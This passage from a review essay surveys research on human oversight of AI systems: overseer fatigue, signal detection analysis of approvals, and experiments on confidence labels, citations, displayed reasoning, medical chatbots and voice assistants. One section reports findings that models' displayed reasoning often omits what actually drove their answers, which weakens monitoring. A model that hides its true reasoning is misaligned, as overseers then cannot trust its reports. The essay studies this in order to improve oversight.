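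Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an overseer must keep a minimum level of understanding of the work, below which a person still has the controls but can't use them sensibly. A programmer could forget the exact syntax of a language, for example, but would still need to reason about how the program might fail. Lin, Ge and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly below this level, because the AI system's help hides the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but designers can't use the threshold without a way to measure it for a particular job.

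During that half hour, the plant operators were building up something close to what researchers now call situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the current state of a process well enough to step in. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes the three levels in the best-known model, by Mica Endsley. The first is perception, such as a pilot reading the altitude. The second is comprehension, or combining the readings to understand what is happening. The third is projection, or predicting what will happen if nobody does anything.

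The consultant perceives that the agent has opened a Friday entry, comprehends that it is the wrong meeting, and projects that six guests are about to get a notification. A trace, which records an agent's plan, steps, reasons and screenshots, can give her a lot to perceive but leave her to do most of the comprehension. One line that reads "next: notify six guests, cannot be undone" would help her more with projection than ten more screenshots. A group at the Dagstuhl seminar similarly recommended that people who remotely supervise driverless cars should see the type of vehicle, where it is, why it needs help and what the options are before they take over.

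### Oversight as signal detection

Even an attentive, well-informed overseer will make some mistakes, because harmful and harmless actions can look alike. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying these mistakes with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. For an overseer who approves or refuses an agent's actions, the signal is a harmful action. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful actions that she refuses, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless actions that she refuses. H means little without F, because an overseer who refuses every action has a perfect hit rate.

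Sensitivity combines the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. The formula assumes that levels of suspicion follow one bell curve for harmful actions and another for harmless ones, and that both curves have the same spread. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, which is 0 for someone who is guessing.

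Suppose an overseer refuses 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.5. She is good at telling them apart. Now suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and follow her through 100,000 actions:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Approved | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |

Only 80 of her 5,075 refusals, about 1.6%, stop something harmful. For each of those 80, she needlessly holds up her own work about 62 times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a needless refusal. If it is 1,000 times as bad, she is doing very well, but it won't feel that way from day to day. She makes the right decision 95% of the time, but she would be right 99.9% of the time if she approved everything without looking. She may also never find out about the 20 harmful actions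 she let through. Almost all her experience therefore suggests that checking is a waste of time. Sterz and colleagues point out that it can be rational to pay less attention to a reliable system, and that people can learn to be careless when nothing bad follows for a while. The rates in this example are invented, and measuring real ones takes experiments with agents.

A designer could try to make her refuse less often. If her false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and her sensitivity stays the same, about one refusal in five is justified, but she catches only 27% of harmful actions. It would be better to raise her sensitivity with clearer information. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, d′ is 3.9 and 44% of her refusals are justified. A designer could also use an automatic reviewer, a model that checks proposed actions in place of a person, to filter out harmless actions until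 1 in 20 of those she sees is harmful. Then 46% of her refusals are justified even at her original hit and false-alarm rates, but no person sees the harmful actions that the filter lets through.

Interfaces can also change how much evidence people want before they decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some got no help, some got recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, while those who only explored the evidence had about the same threshold as people without help. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not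 prevent this shift. The experiment shows that a test of accuracy alone can miss a change in the kind of mistakes people make. It doesn't show that recommendations make people approve more harmful actions, because "yes" meant only that the theme was present.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that before anyone can calculate H and F for unfairness, someone has to choose a standard of fairness, since otherwise there is no way to say which of the overseer's decisions were hits.

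### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to current agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that because developers can't test everything an agent might do before they release it, people have to supervise it as it runs. Products mostly give this job to the user, who is also trying to get her own work done. She has to follow plans, tool calls and explanations that appear faster than she can read them. She gets tired and takes shortcuts, and the more she leaves to the agent, the less she practices the skills she needs to check it.

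Companies may train agents on users' approvals, treating each approval as evidence that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, this training could make the agents' output more confident and easier to skim, which would make the agents even harder to oversee.

The evidence for these steps varies a lot. The claims about fatigue and shortcuts rest on reports from people who use agents and research on how they work. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their support for the claim about skills is less direct. They cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and call it initial evidence. But those people were delegating writing, and the slogan is about overseeing.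 An agent's user both delegates and oversees, so she may well lose skills, which field studies could test. A reviewer who checks agents in the morning and does the same work by hand in the afternoon might keep them. The training loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential" and support with findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them.

Much of the rest of the theory comes by analogy from aviation and process control. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the comparison explicitly. It describes China Airlines Flight 006, which plunged 30,000 feet in 1985 after the crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, and studies in which drivers using adaptive cruise control reacted more slowly to hazards. The analogy is strongest for someone who has to take over halfway through a long task, and weaker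 for attention. The half-hour limit on attention comes from people watching a display on which very little happened, whereas someone who approves 60 prompts in an hour is busy but struggles because the prompts all look alike. The comparison may also make overseeing agents look easier than it is, since pilots practise handling faults in simulators and few users of agents get similar training.

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. "Strategic friction" makes people think at important moments, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's. "Decision design" saves their attention for the choices that need it, by setting limits within which the agent can act freely and by grouping related changes into one review. "Behavioural monitoring" checks whether oversight is still working, for instance by looking for reviews that get shorter while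 the approval rate stays the same. The fourth group is training, which includes regularly doing the work without AI. The fifth is workload and scheduling, with breaks and rotation, and the sixth is roles in which the overseer doesn't benefit from approving. These three mostly need an employer, so they would do little for a consultant who works alone.

One monitoring remedy is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. In the earlier example, ten planted errors per 1,000 actions would raise the share of refusals that catch an error from 1.6% to 15%. They would also give the overseer feedback on what she misses, which she otherwise rarely gets. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling overseers that some errors are tests, and revealing each one right afterwards, might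 avoid this. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The base-rate example suggests another reason to doubt that people will adapt. If agents improve until 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, total harm falls, but the share of refusals that are justified also falls, to about 0.16%. People would then see even fewer failures to learn from.

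Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and some of their own remedies are better tools. But they argue that users rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift.

The last objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, that safety frameworks and laws require oversight now, and that no agent can suit every user because users want conflicting things. They add that training on people's preferences can't be relied on to fix the problem if tired overseers give the ratings. This last point depends on the training loop, the least tested part of their argument, but it suggests that before using approvals as a training signal, developers should check them against an independent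 measure of how well people were overseeing.

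## Experiments: explanations, confidence and pauses shown beside an answer

Many products try to keep users alert by accompanying an AI system's answer with aids such as a confidence score, highlighting on doubtful words, links to sources or an explanation of the reasoning. Others make the user wait or think before the answer appears. Researchers have tested all of these designs in controlled experiments. Most of these designs affect how readily people accept an answer, but few help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

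### How a reliance experiment works

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the usual method to research on how people take advice from each other, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In the AI version, participants answer questions with help from a system that gets some of them wrong. Different groups see different designs, and the researchers compare how often each group accepts right and wrong advice.

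Researchers score the designs by appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines underreliance as rejecting correct advice. A study has to measure both, because a person who rejects everything never overrelies. Some researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how often they switch. This measures how much people rely on the system, but not whether their reliance is appropriate.

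Overall accuracy can mislead as well. Suppose people get 70% of questions right alone and the AI system gets 90%. Anyone who accepts all the system's answers will score 90%, so a design that only makes the system more persuasive will seem to improve people's judgement. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier studies that credited explanations with helping people. In those studies, the system alone would have done better than the person and system together.

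Open-ended work needs a different measure. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers had 77 people do three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation, then measured how much of it affected the final work. People who relied too heavily on the chatbot kept going back to its responses. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking a response.

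### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five: a label reading high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

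The indicators made little difference. Confidence labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, but the gap was only about an eighth of a standard deviation and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Before that, people rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, so they could barely tell the two apart. Wrong answers could have high-confidence labels, so the experiment measured how much the labels swayed people, not whether accurate labels would have helped them.

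Even an accurate confidence label could mislead people. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

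Accurate confidence labels are also hard to produce. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models reported much the same confidence for right and wrong answers, and were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it came from the user. A product that displays such a number gives users what looks like a measurement but barely helps them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

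A single score also can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty at three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions each, with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading that was darker on words the model had given a lower probability.

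The shading made people agree with the AI system more often, 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. They accepted more right answers (89% instead of 83%), but also more wrong ones (57% instead of 52%). Signal detection theory, which the previous section applied to overseers, measures people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) separately from their readiness to accept answers. If accepted right answers are hits and accepted wrong ones are false alarms, d′ is about 0.9 without the shading and 1.0 with it. The shading hardly improved that ability, but it made people readier to accept answers.

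The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw only the answers, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The two groups were about equally accurate. Either the diagram was about as useful as the outside checks it replaced, or neither helped much with questions this hard.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that when some passages are highlighted, users may assume somebody has checked the rest. The method relies partly on disagreement among repeated answers, so it is weakest on the errors that most need highlighting, the false claims that a model repeats every time.

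### Source links

Source links had better results in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that they reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. A company that edits its explanations to read more smoothly could therefore remove a useful warning without making the answers more accurate.

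Links help only if they support the answer and someone checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people typed in their own questions and got answers with no citations, one or five. Citations raised their trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions. People who checked the citations reported less trust, but they chose whether to check, so checking may have lowered their trust, distrust may have led them to check, or both.

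*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for questions about research papers that breaks answers and sources into separate claims and evidence to make checking easier. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with a standard one, but relied on the model about as much. Several edited little because they were short of time. A questionnaire about trust alone would have made the design look more successful than it was.

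### Displayed reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and products often show users some version of it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing the reasoning raised people's agreement with the AI system from 88.7% to 90.7%. The increase was larger, from 77.3% to 81.7%, when participants had more reason to disagree because the researchers had given them a relevant fact and told them that the system lacked it. A brief version of the reasoning had almost the same effect as a long one, so people don't seem to have been weighing the detail.

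Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They showed high-school graduates AI answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The second column of percentages below follows from the accuracy figures in the paper:

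| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Raw reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. Raw reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only about two, and people who saw it were right 60.4% of the time, the same as people who saw arguments for and against. People who saw arguments for and against did accept wrong answers least often, which matters most when such mistakes do serious harm. But with 25 people in each group, each percentage rests on about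 100 judgements, so a six-point difference could easily be chance.

The format of the reasoning also matters, and people are poor judges of which format helps them, so product teams can't rely on satisfaction ratings to choose one. *Graphionale* (2026) presented a model's reasoning either as text or as a graph. On verbal problems, the graph made the model's errors easier to see and brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but they found it demanding and less satisfying. On visual problems, the graph made people's confidence match their accuracy less well, but they rated it as more engaging and helpful.

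### Does the displayed reasoning show what drove the answer?

The reasoning a model shows beside its answer often leaves out some or all of what influenced that answer. One test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert chose C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the remark, its reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests of this kind in which Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had low rates of faithfulness, meaning that their reasoning often failed to reflect what had influenced them. It warns that monitoring such reasoning can give overseers a false sense of security.

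Another test checks whether the answer depends on each step of the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on a set of medical questions. Faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so a designer can't assume that the reasoning shown in a product's "thinking" panel is faithful.

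Reasoning with a low score can still be correct. A model may not need the three steps it writes to recognise that a film review is positive, but those steps may still fairly explain why the review is positive. How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants to check. A valid derivation is enough to check a calculation, however the model arrived at the answer. But reasoning that never mentions sex doesn't show whether an applicant's sex influenced a hiring recommendation.

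Users often don't see the raw reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries, so a summary could leave out a mistake even if the original reasoning was faithful. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even when reasoning is faithful, users can struggle to find an error or see how it affects the answer.

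### The cost of checking

Experiments from before ChatGPT help explain why so many of these additions fail. Bansal and colleagues asked 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. They chose examples on which the AI system was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. For the reviews, they also paid large bonuses for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying a system that was right 84% of the time.

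On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the system's recommendation and a confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the system alone. When they also saw an explanation that highlighted the most influential words, they were right 88% of the time. The explanations helped when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The law questions showed the same pattern, but on the book reviews, explanations helped even when the system was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve the results either.

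Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. A simplified version of the argument fits on one line. Let e be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

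e · L > c

An explanation makes checking more worthwhile only if it lowers c, the effort of checking. If someone has to read a short review anyway, an explanation saves her little effort, so she may as well judge the review herself or trust the system.

To test the argument, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI system that was usually right 80% of the time. Having four exits made overreliance easier to detect, because someone who guesses matches a wrong answer only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time on a yes-or-no question. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the advice was wrong.

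The path did not reduce overreliance on small and medium mazes, but it did on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, because following a line takes much less effort than solving a maze that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and did not reduce overreliance. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted wrong advice. Raising the pay for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. By the formula, if the system is wrong one time in five, checking the answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

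Every wrong answer in these explanations came with a visible error, which language models can't guarantee. A fluent argument for a wrong drug dose may contain no visible error. Explanations of this kind help only if checking them is easier than doing the task and reveals whether the answer is wrong. A link to the exact sentence in a prescribing guide meets both conditions better than three paragraphs of reasoning.

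### Making people think first

A design can make people do some of the thinking before they can accept the answer, rather than make the answer easier to check. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people had to click to see its suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while they saw a message that the system was processing the image.

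These three designs reduced overreliance on wrong ingredient choices to 48%, from 64% with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. When the system was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. But people without AI help found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so wrong suggestions still made people much less accurate, even with forced thinking. Over all questions, forced thinking made almost no difference (57% right, against 56%). A designer would therefore want it mainly where following a wrong suggestion is much worse than missing a right one.

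Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off in which people handled wrong suggestions better with the designs they liked and trusted less. On average, though, people rated the forcing designs significantly more complex, but not significantly less trustworthy or appealing. People who enjoy demanding thinking gained more from these designs on the full task than people who don't, even though they may need the help less.

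In terms of the formula, a forced pause works because it reduces the extra time that checking takes. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves no time by not thinking. But she can spend the 30 seconds looking at her phone, which is one reason to make people do something instead of just wait. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a design that unlocks AI help only after the user has engaged with the task, and compares it with a delay of the same length. It also cites research in which early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time but could hinder them when they had plenty. A fixed delay is therefore likely to be wrong for some users.

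### Do people and AI systems do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of person with AI − average score of comparison) / standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison is strict, and it isn't always the relevant one, for example where the law requires a person to decide. But it shows that simply adding a person to a system doesn't reliably catch the system's mistakes.

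When people alone did better than the AI system alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis kept the interface and the AI system's accuracy the same across different tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the system 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the system 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the system. If so, overseers will be worst at judging when to overrule it on the tasks where they most need help.

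Combinations of people and AI also did better on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19) than on decisions (g = −0.27), although the 0.19 gain was not statistically significant by itself. Whether the system gave explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job, so there was little evidence on whether that works better.

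In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents searched for and analysed studies of generative AI, with small checks by the authors at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI system alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, but the experiments differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the division caused the better results.

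Unlike the 2024 analysis, this one found that people improved more over working alone when the AI system gave explanations. They may not have become better at spotting mistakes, because an explanation that persuades someone to accept every answer will also raise their score if the system is more accurate than they are.

### Experience, stakes and time

People do not reliably learn from experience when to distrust a system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were just as likely to be persuaded by a language model that had been wrong in the last four rounds as by one that had been right. Their reliance fell to around chance level only when they were already very confident in their own answer and feedback had shown the model to be consistently unhelpful. In the formula, the effort of checking is not enough to explain this. People also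 need a reasonable estimate of e, the chance that the advice is wrong, and these participants did not seem to update theirs much.

Real users may be more or less careful than participants in these experiments. A participant who accepts the wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug loses at most a small bonus, while a patient could be harmed. But participants know they are being tested, which may make them more careful. In two of the experiments on language models, half the answers were wrong, so participants had far more reason to check than users of current models usually do. Those answers came from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Better models make e smaller, so by the same formula a check must take less effort to remain worth making.

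Most sessions were also short. Warren and colleagues' participants took about six minutes, Buçinca and colleagues' about 15 and Villavicencio and colleagues' about 24. Vaccaro and colleagues say their combined estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. These experiments also don't show whether people still notice a warning label after seeing it a thousand times or, after a month, still use a 30-second pause to think.

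## Experiments: chat, voice and generated screens compared

Confidence labels, source links and pauses leave the chat window in place. Other experiments replace it with a voice, a dashboard or a screen that a model builds for a single request. Some compare the information a model can provide with what people get from it by chatting. People often prefer the richer interfaces, but only some of the studies checked whether they also learned more or made better decisions.

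### Medical advice through a chat window

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting the data.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to work through scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and, in another version,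 had a different language model play the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | More often than people using the models (odds 1.76 times as high) | About as often as people using the models |

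Information went missing both before and after the model made its suggestions. The models named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants then left that condition out of many of their final answers, and more cases went wrong at this stage than before it.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the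 other to seek emergency care.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The omissions in the opening messages fit the gulf of envisioning, because a patient may not know which symptoms matter. The poor choice among suggestions is a gulf of evaluation. When a chatbot lists a tension headache and meningitis in the same calm tone, it leaves the patient to judge between them, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis, without the medical knowledge to do it.

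The participants were acting out a written case for £2.25, so they may have left out details that someone in pain would have mentioned. But they were also given a description of the symptoms, while real patients have to find their own words. The experiment shows that a lot of information goes missing in chat. It didn't test another interface to the same models, so it can't show how much of that information a form or a checklist would have kept.

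Tests without people would not have revealed the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while people using that model on the scenario scored below 20%. The simulated patients did much better than real people, and they named the right conditions in different scenarios than real people did.

### Newer models and better questions

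The participants used models from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether this will help real users. Tests from 2026 used more recent systems, but with written cases instead of human users, so they can't show whether real users would do better. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to test the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. In borderline cases, its advice changed much more often when the description included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms, and most of these changes were towards less urgent care.

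*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) addresses missing information more directly. It tested 32 models that had to request clinical facts one at a time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and newer models tended to do better. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs skip this stage because they start from a case that somebody has already organized. Doctors do that work by taking a history. In a classic study the paper cites, the referral letter and history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

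A chatbot can take a medical history, but only if people notice its questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google in which people asked about their own health. In the first, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked several questions before answering to one that answered immediately, and all ten replied to its questions. In the next study, the chatbot gave longer answers and put its questions in the middle or at the end. Only one person in ten answered any of them directly, and another thought they were rhetorical questions to think about.

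The team then moved the answer into a column on the right and kept the questions in the main conversation on the left. In a comparison, 130 participants rated this version more helpful and better tailored to them than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference about which to use next time. Google had changed both the layout and the model's tendency to ask questions, so the comparison can't show which helped. It also measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was correct.

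*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared a form and a chatbot that used the same medical reasoning engine, in 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom checker. The chatbot gathered more symptoms and risk factors (a median of 36, against 32 for the form), but its sessions took almost twice as long, and only 54% of people finished, compared with 73% for the form. People chose which tool to use, so some of the difference may come from differences between the two groups of users. The research team included staff of the company that makes both tools.

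Chat users were also far more likely to report a stressful situation (13.3%, against 1% of form users). But the chatbot asked an open question about recent changes in their lives and the form didn't, so the difference isn't good evidence that people open up more in conversation. A designer could get much of the same benefit by adding a text box to the form.

### Text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice

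Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied whether a more human-like chatbot affects people's social lives. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, included Pattie Maes, who had defended software agents against Shneiderman in 1997. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned people to talk about anything they liked, personal topics such as gratitude, or impersonal ones such as how history shaped technology.

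People used the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. Among people with similar usage, those with either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those with text. For loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, the regression coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one. For dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, they were −0.07 and −0.11. These advantages faded with longer daily use. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less with other people and showed more signs of problematic use than those with text.

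Adjusting for usage makes these results harder to interpret. The voices led people to talk for longer, so comparing people with equal usage leaves out any effect the voices had by increasing usage. Someone who typed for six minutes a day may also have been a keener user than someone who talked for six minutes. A designer who wants to predict what adding a voice to a product will do needs the total effect, including that of the extra use.

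In all groups, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But the researchers didn't assign people to use it more or less, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and holidays or the season could have caused them instead.

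The trial can't separate the effect of how the expressive voice sounded from the effect of what it said, because the researchers' instructions changed both. Names, faces and first-person speech are separate cues that a product could use without a voice. Some of what makes a chatbot seem human is in the conversation itself. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which people chatting with dermatologists posing as a chatbot sent more messages, answered more questions and expressed more appreciation than people chatting with language models. Wording can also have an effect. In the medical trial, one participant justified a decision by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

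### How a model turns a request into a screen

A generated interface is a screen or control that an AI system composes for the task at hand. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that answers any request with a complete web page. The model receives the request and long instructions containing the aim, planning advice, examples and technical rules. It can use tools such as web search and image generation, and it writes the code for the page. Small programs then fix common errors before the user's browser displays it. When someone asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals, the system made a page with sliders for building a snowflake shape one step at a time. Google has added the system to its Gemini app as an experiment, according to a Google Research blog post also titled *Generative UI*.

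Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, describe a system from Stanford that plans the screen more explicitly. A language model first turns the request into a list of goals and features. It then draws up a map of the screens and the routes between them. For a request to understand quantum physics, the map led from a home page to tutorials, a simulation and a glossary. The model also describes how each part of the screen should behave, in the form of a finite state machine:

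M = (S, E, δ, s₀)

S is the set of states the part can be in, E is the set of things the user can do to it, δ is the rule that gives the next state, and s₀ is the starting state. A pop-up glossary, for example, has the states "closed" and "open", and starts closed. It opens when the user clicks on a term and closes when they click on the cross. The model writes the code using this plan, a library of ready-made parts such as maps and charts, and examples from the web.

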